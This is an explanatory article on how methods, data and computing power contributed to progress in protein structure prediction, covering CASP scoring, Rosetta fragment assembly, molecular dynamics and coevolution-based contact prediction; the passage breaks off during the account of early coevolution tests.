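# Methods and computing power in protein structure prediction, from early CASP rounds to AlphaFold and after

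## What CASP measures and what counts as method, data and computing power

Protein structure prediction is the task of computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Since 1994 researchers have tested their prediction programs every two years in a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). For most of that time the programs did badly on proteins unlike any already in the archives. Between 2016 and 2020, accuracy on those proteins rose from poor to nearly as good as laboratory measurement. The last part of that rise came with AlphaFold 2, a neural network system from DeepMind. Over the same years researchers changed their methods, the archives of biological data grew and computers became much faster, so the improvement has several possible causes.

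### Proteins and the size of the search

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds, which a cell links in the order a gene specifies. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. A short protein has fewer than a hundred residues and a large one has thousands. Most chains collapse into a compact shape soon after the cell makes them. A protein's fold is the overall path of its backbone, that is, which stretches wind into helices, which lie side by side as sheets, and how these pieces pack together. Two proteins can have the same fold and still differ in many details.

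A protein's shape largely determines what it does. An enzyme works because a pocket on its surface fits a particular molecule, and many drugs work by filling such a pocket. Experimenters can determine a structure by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) or cryo-electron microscopy, but a single structure can take years of trial and error on equipment costing millions of dollars, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its CASP14 result. Reading a sequence from a genome is cheap by comparison. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed in 1961 that a protein's sequence encodes its folded structure, with some important exceptions, so in principle a computer could predict the structure from the sequence without laboratory experiments.

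A computer cannot predict a protein's structure by trying every shape and keeping the best, because there are too many shapes, as Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the late 1960s. Even if each residue could take only three positions relative to its neighbour, a chain of 100 residues would have 3^100 possible shapes, about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a billion billion shapes per second would need roughly a trillion times the age of the universe to get through them. Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has around 10^300 possible shapes. Proteins cannot fold by random search either. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites a calculation that random search would take a 100-residue protein about 10^52 years, whereas most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Biophysicists now explain the difference by a funnel-shaped energy landscape,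 in which most routes lead downhill towards the final shape.

One could instead use molecular dynamics, which simulates the physics and lets the chain slide down the funnel. This approach has folded small proteins of 10 to 80 residues, partly thanks to computers built for the purpose, but as of 2021 it had not folded larger ones. For those, faster hardware alone was never going to be enough, and a program also needs some guide to the small region of shapes worth considering. Bouatta and colleagues point out that such a region exists because only some shapes are physically stable and evolution has explored only some of those.

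### How the contest works

CASP began because nobody could tell which prediction methods worked. Several groups reported rapid progress in the early 1990s, but Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues therefore set up a test in which predictors could not know the answers beforehand.

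The organisers ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures are nearly finished, or finished but unpublished, and release only the sequences. Research groups then have about three weeks to send in their models, and automatic servers have two or three days. In CASP7 (2006), each group could submit up to five models per protein and had to mark one as its best guess. To keep the test fair, the largest suppliers of structures agreed to a three-week hold in the public archive before release, as Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. Information on four proteins still came out early, and the organisers dropped those proteins. Independent assessors judged the models without knowing who had made them, and learned the names only after presenting their conclusions to one another.

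Participation grew from 35 groups in the first round to 253 in CASP7. In 2020, the CASP14 organisers handled more than 67,000 predictions from 215 methods.

Targets vary widely in difficulty, mainly depending on whether a relative of the protein already has a known structure. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor tend to keep the same fold long after their sequences have diverged. A program that finds such a relative can use its structure as a template, and CASP calls these targets template-based modelling targets. A free modelling target has no known structure that could usefully guide the prediction. Some targets fall in between, and CASP14 used four classes, from easy template-based modelling to free modelling. The organisers also divide large proteins into domains, stretches of chain that fold more or less independently, and score many of these separately as "evaluation units".

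The free modelling category matters most for explaining the breakthrough. On an easy template target, a decent program from 2006 could already produce a model close to the experimental structure, because it could copy most of the structure from a related protein in the archive.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It looks at one atom per residue, the alpha carbon in the backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure, searching for superpositions that bring as many residues as possible close to their true positions. It then finds the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; an atom is one or two ångströms across.) In symbols,

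GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4,

where P1 is the percentage within 1 ångström, and so on.

If a model of a 100-residue protein places 40 residues within 1 ångström of their true positions, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and 95 within 8, its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75. The counts are cumulative, so the 40 best-placed residues get full credit, the next 20 get three quarters, the next 20 get half, and the next 15 get a quarter. The last five get no credit, however far beyond 8 ångströms they are.

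CASP preferred GDT_TS to the older root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) because of that last property. RMSD squares every error before averaging. If those five stray residues were 40 ångströms out of place, they alone would raise this model's RMSD to about 9 ångströms under the same superposition, making a mostly good model look like a failure.

A random model scores about 20. Above 50, the overall fold is usually right, but many parts are several ångströms out of place. Around 90, the model's accuracy is comparable to that of an experimental structure. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the official overview of CASP14, equate 90 with an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms and 80 with about 2.5. Even a flawless program would be very unlikely to score 100, because the experimental structures contain errors.

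These thresholds are rules of thumb, and experts set them differently. Lupas and colleagues, who served as assessors in CASP14, reserve experimental accuracy for scores above 95, and Bouatta and colleagues require 70 to call the overall topology correct. The score also has limitations at both ends of the scale. At the low end, the free modelling assessors in CASP7 found it good enough to shortlist models but had to inspect the structures by eye to rank them. At the high end, a good average can hide an error in the few residues that bind a drug, as the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2018) objected in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a widely read blog post on that round.

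The significance of a ten-point gain in GDT_TS therefore depends on the starting score. Going from 40 to 50 may turn a wrong fold into a right one, while going from 80 to 90 refines the details of a fold that was already right. Points gained per unit of computing power are thus not directly comparable across the scale.

### The curve to be explained

The most familiar picture of progress is a bar chart from DeepMind's announcement. It shows the best team's median free modelling score in each round from CASP7 to CASP14, counting the best of the team's five models for each target. The figures for the early rounds are imprecise. Stanford University's annual AI Index (2021) redrew the chart, and Our World in Data (2022) used a digitising tool to read its widely used figures off the redrawn version. Bouatta and colleagues give the medians in print for the last three rounds.

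| Round | Year | Best team's median GDT_TS, free modelling |
|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP11 | 2006–2014 | below 40, no sustained rise |
| CASP12 | 2016 | about 40 |
| CASP13 | 2018 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 | 2020 | 87.0 |

Other accounts also describe a long period of little progress. Lupas and colleagues describe progress as largely at a standstill from CASP5, in 2002, until CASP12. AlQuraishi plotted the mean scores of the leading groups and found the curve basically flat for about ten years before CASP10, with only slight signs of improvement in CASP11. Scores then rose by about 19 points in two years and another 28 in the next two.

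The size of the jumps depends on the statistic, however. According to the organisers' summary on the CASP website, the average score of the best models on free modelling targets rose from 52.9 in CASP12 to 65.7 in CASP13. That is a gain of about 13 points, compared with 19 for the best team's median. Both figures are correct, but the organisers pick the best model for each target from all the entrants, while DeepMind's chart follows a single group in each round. The organisers' method gives a higher starting point because different groups did well on different proteins.

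A more awkward problem is that every round uses new proteins. Abriata and Dal Peraro warn in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that the exact definition of a free modelling unit might vary from year to year, although they judged CASP12 and CASP13 to be of roughly similar difficulty. CASP13 also had only 32 free modelling units and CASP14 only 23, so a handful of unusual proteins can shift a median.

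Some of the drift is in a known direction. The assessors' paper *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* notes that the organisers decide where to cut a protein partly by whether any group placed two segments correctly relative to each other. As programs improve, the units tend to become larger and harder, which hides some of the improvement. Target structures had also grown substantially since CASP11. The free modelling class also depends on what the archive holds at the time, so a protein with no usable template in 2006 might well have had one by 2016 and counted as an easier target.

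Near the top of the scoring range, limits in the experimental data make scores harder to interpret. In CASP14, most of the free modelling targets came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-electron microscopy or NMR, while 90% of the easiest targets came from higher-resolution X-ray data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether the slightly lower scores on hard targets reflected worse predictions or less accurate experiments.

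These effects are far too small to explain a rise from 40 to 87, but they make a difference of three or four points between rounds weak evidence of real change. Since 2020 the measure has been of little use for tracking progress on single chains. The official overview of CASP16, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, reports a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none by 2024, which is consistent with scores being near their maximum.

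### Structures and sequences

Almost every system in the field uses two kinds of data. The first is experimentally determined structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held about 170,000 of them in late 2020, after decades of laboratory work. The PDB supplies the templates for template-based modelling and the main training data for neural networks, which learn by comparing their predictions with the experimental structures. Most of its entries come from crystallography, so a network trained on the archive learns the shapes proteins take under conditions in which they crystallise, which are not always the shapes they have in a cell.

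UniProt, the main public sequence database, listed 180 million sequences in 2020, roughly a thousand for every structure in the PDB. A single sequence doesn't give a protein's shape, but a family of related sequences contains clues to it, which programs extract using a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). The program uses the target's sequence to search the databases for proteins in other organisms that share an ancestor with the target protein, then lines up the sequences in rows so that each column holds corresponding residues.

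If one column of the alignment shows the same amino acid in nearly every row, that residue is probably important to the protein's structure or function. If two distant columns tend to change together, the two residues may well touch in the folded protein, since a mutation in one favors a compensating mutation in the other. Biologists call this pattern coevolution. Detecting it requires many rows, and a target with few known relatives gives a "shallow" alignment with little signal. AlQuraishi attributes the weak performance of coevolution methods in CASP11 to shallow alignments.

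Genome sequencing kept adding sequences in bulk, but AlQuraishi observed in 2018 that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and that waiting for more would therefore not help. If more data drove the jump after 2016, that data was more likely sequences than structures.

### Method, data and three kinds of computing

Method here means a system's design, as distinct from how much data and computing power it uses. For a neural network, this includes the architecture (how its layers connect), the data representation (for instance, whether it predicts that two residues touch or how far apart they are), the loss function (the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce) and the training procedure. For older programs without a neural network, it includes the energy formula and the rules for moving the protein chain. Data means the amount and kind of structures and sequences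 available to the system.

Most changes are easy to classify as data or method. Doubling the number of sequences in the database changes the data, while giving the network the same alignment in raw form instead of as summary statistics changes the method. A few are harder to classify. When a network trains on its own confident predictions, for example, its training set grows without any new laboratory measurements, and it seems best to count that as part of the training procedure. Researchers usually find out what one component contributes through an ablation, in which they remove or change the component, run the system again and measure the loss of accuracy.

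Computing power is a count of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Few papers give this count, but readers can estimate it by multiplying the number of processors, the operations each performs per second and the running time. A hundred chips, each capable of 10^14 operations per second, could perform at most 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of their maximum speed the total would be about 5 × 10^21.

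Those operations can go to quite different purposes:

- **Training compute** is what a group spends on fitting the model's parameters in the final training run. The group pays it once, however many proteins the model later predicts.
- **Search compute** is what the program spends on predicting one protein, for instance on generating thousands of candidate shapes and choosing among them.
- **Research compute** is what the group spent beforehand on experiments and discarded runs, before it knew which model to train.

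Early structure prediction programs had little or no training in this sense and used nearly all their computing for search. Neural networks do much of their computing during training, which matters a great deal when people want structures for many proteins. At one processor-hour per protein, the 180 million sequences in UniProt would take a single processor about 20,000 years.

Search can also make up for an older model, up to a point. In CASP16, one team compared its own AlphaFold 2 installation, which generated hundreds or thousands of candidate structures per target, with a public server running the newer AlphaFold 3, which generated about five. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports that on 12 single-chain proteins, the top-ranked predictions averaged 82.5 GDT_TS for AlphaFold 2 and 83.0 for AlphaFold 3. Comparing accuracy without the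 number of candidates would miss most of the difference in search effort.

CASP's deadlines, three weeks for research groups and two to three days for servers, limit how much compute can be used for search. The rules don't limit compute for training or failed experiments.

Research compute is the hardest to see from outside. AlQuraishi thought the ideas behind the first AlphaFold were simple and elegant, but doubted that its developers would have found them without the machines and staff to try many alternatives quickly. If he is right, some of the apparent gain in method came from computing that the description of the finished system leaves out.

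Even the more visible kinds of computing power are poorly documented. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, searched around 200 publications from CASP7 to CASP13 for the computing power behind each model and could extract figures for only five models, including the two AlphaFold systems. For most entrants since 2006, computing power has to be estimated from hardware descriptions, running times and guesswork, even though the accuracy of almost every entrant is recorded to a decimal place.

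## Fragment assembly and distributed computing in the early CASP rounds

Before neural networks, programs for free modelling targets generated thousands or millions of candidate shapes for a protein and kept the ones that scored best. The best known of them, Rosetta, came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which could also use volunteers' home computers around the world. Even with this computing power, search alone did not solve the hard targets.

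### Building a protein from fragments

A short stretch of protein chain tends to take one of a few shapes, depending on its sequence. In 1994 James Bowie and David Eisenberg used this regularity to model small helical proteins from pieces of known structures. Baker's group developed the idea into Rosetta in 1997, as *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* describes.

Rosetta begins by collecting fragments of known structures. For each position in the target, it looks for fragments whose sequence and likely local shape (helix, strand or loop) resemble the target's. It typically keeps about 25 fragments of nine residues to build most of the structure and 200 fragments of three residues for smaller adjustments, according to *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality*. Using fragments shrinks the search. A chain of 90 residues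 with three positions per residue has about 9 × 10^42 possible shapes. If the chain is instead divided into ten stretches with 25 possible fragments each, it has about 10^14. Rosetta's actual number is higher because fragments overlap and can start anywhere.

Rosetta explores this smaller space by a Monte Carlo search, that is, by making random changes and keeping or rejecting each one by a rule that involves chance:

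1. Start with the chain fully stretched out.
2. Pick a random stretch and give its backbone the angles of a random fragment from the collection for that position.
3. Compute the energy of the new shape. This is a score that should be lowest for the true structure, with terms for such things as atoms that collide or water-repelling residues left exposed on the surface.
4. If the energy has fallen, keep the change. If it has risen by an amount ΔE, keep the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T), and otherwise undo it.
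5. Repeat many times, lowering T as the search goes on.

T acts as a temperature. With T at 2, a change that raises the energy by 4 units is accepted with probability exp(−2), about one time in seven. Occasionally accepting such changes helps the chain escape from a local minimum, a shape that every small change makes worse even though much better shapes exist.

During the initial search, Rosetta represents each side chain (the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the backbone) as a single blob. It then adds all the atoms and refines the model. Around 2009, a processor needed about an hour to refine one model of 100 residues, nearly twice as long as the initial search, according to *Prospects for de novo phasing with de novo protein models*. Refinement usually moves the backbone by less than 2 ångströms, but it makes the energy a far better guide to which models are close to the true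 structure.

A single fragment assembly run often gets stuck. Kandathil, Handl and Lovell (2016), in *Toward a detailed understanding of search trajectories in fragment assembly approaches*, followed individual runs and found one in which the energy kept changing, as if the search were still active, while most of the moves only flipped one loose end of the chain. Users had learned by experience that many short runs, each with its own series of random moves, worked better than one long run with the same total number of moves. More sophisticated search strategies could not reliably beat these brute-force restarts.

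The other leading program, I-TASSER, came from Yang Zhang's laboratory and relied more heavily on templates. It first "threads" the target sequence through known structures, testing how well the sequence would fit each one. It then cuts out the stretches that fit and reassembles them by Monte Carlo search, building any missing parts from scratch. I-TASSER runs many copies of this search at different temperatures and swaps copies between temperatures, so that one stuck at a low temperature can escape at a higher one. It groups the resulting shapes by similarity, treats the largest clusters as the most likely answers and repeats the assembly from those clusters. Zhang's automatic server ranked first in CASP7, CASP8 and CASP10, and second in CASP9.

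Both programs took their building blocks from the PDB, so they depended on data as well as on search.

### Progress from CASP1 to CASP10

In the first CASP round, in 1994, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random. Even with a template, predictors had trouble producing a model closer to the target than the template itself. Lupas and colleagues recall that attempts to improve models by minimising a physical energy seemed only to make them worse. The second round went slightly better.

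Most of the later gains came from finding more of a target's evolutionary relatives. A simple search compares the target's sequence with others letter by letter and misses relatives that have diverged too far. The newer tools first gathered the target's close relatives and recorded which amino acids appeared at each position. They then searched again with this profile, which can match a distant relative that shares few letters with the target. Each improvement in detection allowed some apparently hopeless targets to be modeled from templates. Between CASP3 and CASP5, this mostly improved predictions for targets of intermediate difficulty.

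Moult and colleagues report that the accuracy of typical mid-range template models roughly doubled between the first round and CASP7 in 2006. For most template targets in CASP7, the best model was more accurate than a copy of the single closest known structure. No model in CASP5 beat the best template by more than 10% in GDT_TS, but four did in CASP6 and seven in CASP7.

Detecting distant relatives well did not need much computing either. HHpred, a server built around this search, was the most accurate server on template targets in CASP9 (2010) and ran about 350 times faster than the other leading groups' servers, according to *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling*. The growth of the PDB helped everyone who used templates. In CASP9, 121 targets had a suitable template and 26 did not. In CASP10, 111 had one and 15 did not.

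Between 1994 and 2006, template-free prediction advanced from near-random models to some impressive ones, but only for small proteins. Physics-based methods had a few striking successes on these small targets but did not scale to larger ones. A decade later, Kandathil and colleagues still described fragment assembly as the leading approach to template-free prediction, but found that it was less accurate for larger proteins, especially when the fold brought together residues from distant parts of the chain. Fragments carry information about local shape, so they help little in predicting which distant parts touch.

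The CASP organisers wrote in 2007 that further progress would require bringing more physics back into modelling. That was a reasonable guess at the time, and several groups were already assembling very large amounts of computing power for that purpose.

### Volunteers' computers and Anton

Rosetta is well suited to distributed computing because its runs are independent. A thousand computers can make a thousand models at once without exchanging information. Baker's group launched Rosetta@home in 2005, as *Better together* recounts, to run on volunteers' idle computers. By 2009 it had more than 150,000 computers, about half of them available at any one time.

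Folding@home, from Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford, used about 100,000 processors in a similar way, but to run molecular dynamics. Its main purpose was to study how proteins fold, and CASP was secondary. Molecular dynamics is harder to spread over many machines because each step of a simulation depends on the one before. A step covers about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating a millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps in sequence. A hundred thousand home computers can run that many short simulations at once, but they can't speed up one long simulation by the same factor.

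D. E. Shaw Research instead built a supercomputer called Anton for this one task, with chips designed to calculate the forces between atoms. In 2011 the company published simulations of twelve small proteins, from the 10-residue chignolin and the 20-residue Trp-cage to an 80-residue piece of the lambda repressor, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria. Over simulated times of roughly 100 microseconds to a millisecond, all twelve repeatedly folded into structures close to those found by experiment. This was strong evidence that the simulated physics was accurate enough to find a protein's fold, at least for proteins like these. But the twelve proteins fold unusually fast, and CASP's hard targets were often several times larger, so each step of a simulation took more computation. Physical simulation therefore needed too much computing power to be a general method of prediction.

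### A tenfold increase in computing with the method held fixed

Rosetta@home also made possible a rare controlled measurement. Comparisons between CASP rounds mix changes in computing with changes in method and data. Baker's group kept the program the same and simply made more models for each protein. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* analyses the results in an appendix, fitting a straight line to the score against the logarithm of computing power, with ten data points for each class of target. Converted to the 0 to 100 scale, the fitted lines are:

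| Target class | Fitted score at one unit of computing | Gain per tenfold increase in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (free modelling) | 32.1 | 0.3 points |
| Medium | 65.6 | 0.8 points |
| Easy (template-based) | 77.0 | 0.6 points |

The appendix is inconsistent about the size of these gains. Its regression table gives slopes of 0.003, 0.008 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, which are the figures above, but its text describes the same results as improvements of 3%, 8% and 6%. Relative to the starting scores, the gains are all about 1%. As shares of the full scale, they are 0.3%, 0.8% and 0.6%, so the percentages in the text appear to be ten times too large.

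The rest of the table suggests that the slopes are right. In a regression with one variable, the F statistic is the square of the ratio of the slope to its standard error. For hard targets F is 26.9, so the slope should be about 5.2 times its standard error. A slope of 0.003 then implies a standard error of about 0.0006, which rounds to the printed 0.001. A slope of 0.03 would imply a standard error of about 0.006, which doesn't match the table.

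If a tenfold increase in computing power added 3 points on hard targets, a gain of 10 points would take about 2,000 times the computing power, which a determined group could hope to obtain within some years. If it added only 0.3 points, the same gain would take about 33 tenfold increases, a factor of 10^33. The linear trend should not be expected to hold that far, but no plausible computer would have raised this version of Rosetta from the low thirties to the 58.9 that the winning group reached in CASP13.

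Computing power accounts for 77% to 97% of the variance in these results, which the paper acknowledges is unsurprising when nothing else changes. A high percentage doesn't mean the effect is large, because it measures how closely the points follow the line, and a nearly flat line can fit very well. The same paper's better-known regression, across five different systems, associates each tenfold increase in computing power with a gain of 6.7 points, about twenty times the slope for hard targets here, but the methods also changed in that comparison.

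The experiment measures only the return on making more models with one program. An improvement in method, such as a better search, could get more out of the same computing. *Improved fragment-based protein structure prediction by redesign of search heuristics* describes changes to Rosetta's search that found near-correct shapes more often on many of 59 test proteins, with a similar number of energy evaluations.

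### When more search would have helped

A search of this kind can fail because it never reaches the true structure, or because it reaches it but ranks a wrong structure above it. Kim, Blum and colleagues (2009), in *Sampling Bottlenecks in De novo Protein Structure Prediction*, used Rosetta@home to find out which was happening. They ran Rosetta on 32 small proteins of 49 to 128 residues, starting each from a stretched-out chain. They also refined each protein's experimental structure with the same energy function to see how well it would have scored.

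For nine proteins, the lowest-energy model was accurate to about 2 ångströms. Two of these needed fewer than a hundred runs and two needed more than a million. For 17 proteins, Rosetta never reached the true structure, although that structure had lower energy than anything it found. For the remaining six, some wrong model had lower energy than the true structure. So sampling was the main obstacle in most failures. The test set was favourable, however, because the researchers had chosen proteins for which Rosetta could get within 4 ångströms and left out the more complex folds.

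How much more sampling would the 17 have needed? Kim and colleagues could not count successes that never occurred, so they broke the problem into parts. They found that Rosetta got most of each protein's local features right quite often, but that some proteins had one to three "linchpin" features it almost never hit on, such as an unusual bend at a single residue or a particular pairing between two strands. The chance of success in one run is then roughly

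P(true structure) = P(linchpins right) × P(true structure, given that the linchpins are right).

Rerunning Rosetta with the linchpins forced to their correct values gave an estimate of the second factor. For a fragment of a ribosomal protein (PDB 1ctf), the two factors were about 3.6 × 10^−6 and 4.7 × 10^−4. Their product is 1.7 × 10^−9, or one success in 588 million runs. For proteins that Rosetta had solved without help, most of these estimates were within a factor of three of the observed rate.

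At an hour and a half per model, 588 million runs would take about 100,000 processor-years. All of Rosetta@home would have needed about a year for this one small protein. Fixing the three linchpin features at their correct values cut the number of runs needed by a factor of nearly 280,000.

### When more search could not help

Extra computing could not help with the six proteins whose wrong models had lower energy than the true structure. The program submits the lowest-energy shape it has found. A longer search gets it closer to the lowest possible energy, and if a wrong shape has that energy, a perfect search will always return that shape. A short search may even do better by luck, because it can find the true structure without finding the wrong one with lower energy.

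In *Four Small Puzzles That Rosetta Doesn't Solve*, Das (2011) isolated this problem by choosing molecules so small that sampling could hardly be the cause. One was Trp-cage, the 20-residue protein that also folded on Anton. Rosetta's best model had an energy of −40.4 units, against −38.1 for the optimised experimental structure, but its central side chain pointed the wrong way. A second search method, based on different principles, gave the same wrong result. Generating up to a million models instead of 20,000 did not significantly lower the energy. Rosetta also gave a wrong shape a lower energy than the right one in the other three cases: a 13-residue snail toxin, a loop from a barley protein and a tiny piece of RNA.

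Das traced the errors to simplifications in the energy function. It treated water crudely, for example, and left out electrical forces other than hydrogen bonds. Years of adjusting individual terms had brought few substantial improvements, partly because the terms depend on one another.

Bowman and Pande (2009), in *The Roles of Entropy and Kinetics in Structure Prediction*, found that Rosetta's all-atom energy could distinguish the true structures of diverse proteins, and that the difficulty was finding them. This is compatible with Das's finding, despite the apparent conflict, because the size of the protein matters. In a larger protein, the true structure has many more favourable contacts than a wrong one, so its energy can be much lower despite errors in the energy function, although the search is far harder. In a very small protein, the energy difference is small, and Das also required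 accuracy within 1 ångström.

To predict the structures of larger proteins, Rosetta most needed information about where to search. In 11 of the 16 proteins for which Kim and colleagues identified linchpins, at least one linchpin was a contact between two particular residues, often far apart in the sequence. Attempts to make Rosetta sample rare features more often in general had not worked well, because it then got the common features wrong more often. The information had to be specific to the protein, and Kim and colleagues could supply it only because they already knew the structure. Laboratory measurements could sometimes provide it instead. With partial NMR data, Rosetta consistently produced accurate structures for proteins of up to 120 residues.

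## Coevolution methods: reading contacts from related sequences

Rosetta failed on many proteins because it rarely found a few crucial contacts between residues far apart in the chain. From about 2009, researchers learned to predict such contacts from the sequences of a protein's relatives. The calculations needed only a desktop computer, but they worked well only for proteins with many sequenced relatives.

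### Why plain correlation misleads

Suppose a large residue and a small one touch in the tightly packed core of a protein. A mutation that enlarges the small one destabilises the protein, and natural selection usually removes it, but the mutation can survive if the neighbour shrinks to make room. Over time, some members of the family will have the large residue at one position and some at the other, so the two columns of the alignment vary together. Residues with opposite charges can trade places in the same way.

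The idea of inferring contacts from correlated mutations goes back to a 1994 paper by Göbel and colleagues, according to *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction*. For over fifteen years the predictions were poor. A common measure of the correlation between two columns i and j was their mutual information,

MI_ij = Σ f_ij(A,B) ln [ f_ij(A,B) / ( f_i(A) f_j(B) ) ],

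where f_i(A) is the share of sequences with amino acid A in column i, f_ij(A,B) is the share with A in column i and B in column j, and the sum runs over all pairs of amino acids. It is zero if the columns vary independently.

Lupas and colleagues trace the long failure to this habit of analysing one pair at a time. If residue 1 touches residue 2, and residue 2 touches residue 3, then residues 1 and 3 will also correlate, even if they are far apart. A small example shows how to separate the two kinds of correlation. Describe each residue by a single number, such as its size, scaled so that every position has a variance of 1. Let neighbours correlate at 0.5. If position 3 depends on position 1 only through position 2, the two ends correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance matrix and its inverse are then:

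```
Covariance                  Inverse
1.00   0.50   0.25           1.33   −0.67    0.00
0.50   1.00   0.50          −0.67    1.67   −0.67
0.25   0.50   1.00           0.00   −0.67    1.33
```

The inverse has a zero for positions 1 and 3. Apart from a common factor, that entry equals the product of the two neighbour correlations minus the correlation of the ends, here 0.25 − 0.25. It vanishes exactly when position 2 accounts for the whole correlation between the ends. If the ends correlated at 0.4 instead, the entry would be about −0.28, a sign that they also influence each other directly. (Positive couplings have a minus sign in the inverse.)

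### The Potts model and two ways to fit it

Real residues are not numbers on a scale. Each column of an alignment can hold any of 20 amino acids, or a gap where a sequence has no matching residue, which makes 21 states. Direct coupling analysis (DCA) therefore uses a Potts model, which comes from the physics of interacting particles that can each be in one of several states. The model gives a probability to every possible sequence of length L:

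P(A_1, …, A_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σ_i h_i(A_i) + Σ_{i<j} e_ij(A_i, A_j) ].

The single-site term h_i(A) is high if position i favours amino acid A regardless of the rest of the sequence. The pair term e_ij(A,B) is high if A at position i is compatible with B at position j. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To fit the model, a program searches for terms that reproduce the observed frequencies of amino acids in single columns and in pairs of columns. Of the many models that could reproduce these frequencies, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. Because the program fits all pairs at once, two positions that are correlated only through a third need no pair term between them.

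The obstacle is Z, a sum over all 21^L possible sequences, or about 10^132 for a protein of 100 residues. The first version of DCA, from 2009, approximated it with an iterative scheme that took a desktop computer about two days for 70 columns. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, replaced this scheme with a mean-field approximation, which treats the couplings as weak. The pair terms then come from a single matrix inversion:

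e_ij(A,B) = −(C^−1)_ij(A,B), where C_ij(A,B) = f_ij(A,B) − f_i(A) f_j(B).

This is the three-position calculation again, with 20 rows and columns for each position instead of one. (The 21st state is redundant because the frequencies add up to 1.) It ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the iterative scheme, so a calculation that had taken two days would take a few minutes at most.

But real alignments have too few sequences for a stable inversion. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, each with 400 independent terms, so the method must estimate about 2 million values from perhaps a few thousand sequences. Many combinations of amino acids never occur, and the matrix then has no inverse. Morcos and colleagues solved this by adding artificial counts in which all amino acids are equally common, with as much total weight as the real data.

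The second kind of fit, which *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) applied to Potts models of proteins, uses a pseudolikelihood. It considers how well the model predicts each residue from all the others in the same sequence:

P(A_i | the rest) = exp[ h_i(A_i) + Σ_{j≠i} e_ij(A_i, A_j) ] / Σ_a exp[ h_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} e_ij(a, A_j) ].

The sum in the denominator runs over the 21 states of one position, so Z drops out. The program adjusts the terms step by step to get the best predictions across the whole alignment, with a penalty on large values. This takes longer than one inversion but gives better contacts. *Benchmarking inverse statistical approaches for protein structure and design* (2016) compared the methods on four simplified model proteins for which exact calculations are possible. Mean-field and pseudolikelihood both generally beat mutual information, and pseudolikelihood beat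 mean-field on all four proteins.

The best-known programs differ mainly in how they fit the model. EVfold began with the mean-field inversion and later added a pseudolikelihood version. GREMLIN, which Baker's group combined with Rosetta, and CCMpred both use pseudolikelihood. PSICOV, from David Jones's group at University College London, inverts the covariance matrix with a penalty that pushes most couplings to zero, which makes sense because most pairs of residues in a protein don't touch. Potts models are still used, and a new package for fitting them, *adabmDCA 2.0* (2025), came out long after neural networks had overtaken them in structure prediction.

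### The first large tests

Related sequences are not independent evidence. If biologists have sequenced fifty strains of one bacterium, the fifty nearly identical copies of a protein provide little more information than one copy. Morcos and colleagues therefore weighted each sequence by 1/m, where m is the number of sequences in the alignment more than 80% identical to it, including itself. The sum of the weights, called the effective number of sequences (M_eff), was typically a third to a half of the raw number.

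They tested the mean-field method on 131 protein families, mostly bacterial, each with an M_eff above 1,000 and at least two good crystal structures. For each family, they ranked pairs of positions by the strength of their direct coupling, leaving out pairs close together in the chain. On average, 84% of the top 20 pairs were true contacts. Mutual information did worse by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the difference grew further down the list. With a tolerance of 30% errors, direct coupling gave at least 52 usable pairs for half the structures, compared with 5 for mutual information. Mutual information also often picked pairs clustered around a few residues, which provide little information about the rest of the fold.

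Some of the apparent errors were real contacts between copies of the same protein. Evolution had preserved these contacts as well as the fold of each copy. In one bacterial protein that forms a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs were more than 10 ångströms apart within a single copy but within 5 ångströms of each other between neighbouring copies.

Contacts are useful for structure prediction only if they are enough to determine the fold. Marks, Colwell and colleagues tested this in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011) by running EVfold on 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues. They started from a stretched-out chain and used no templates or fragments. They fed the predicted contacts, helices and strands into the kind of software used to determine structures from NMR data, which generated 400 to 560 candidate models per protein. The program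 then selected one without using the known structure.

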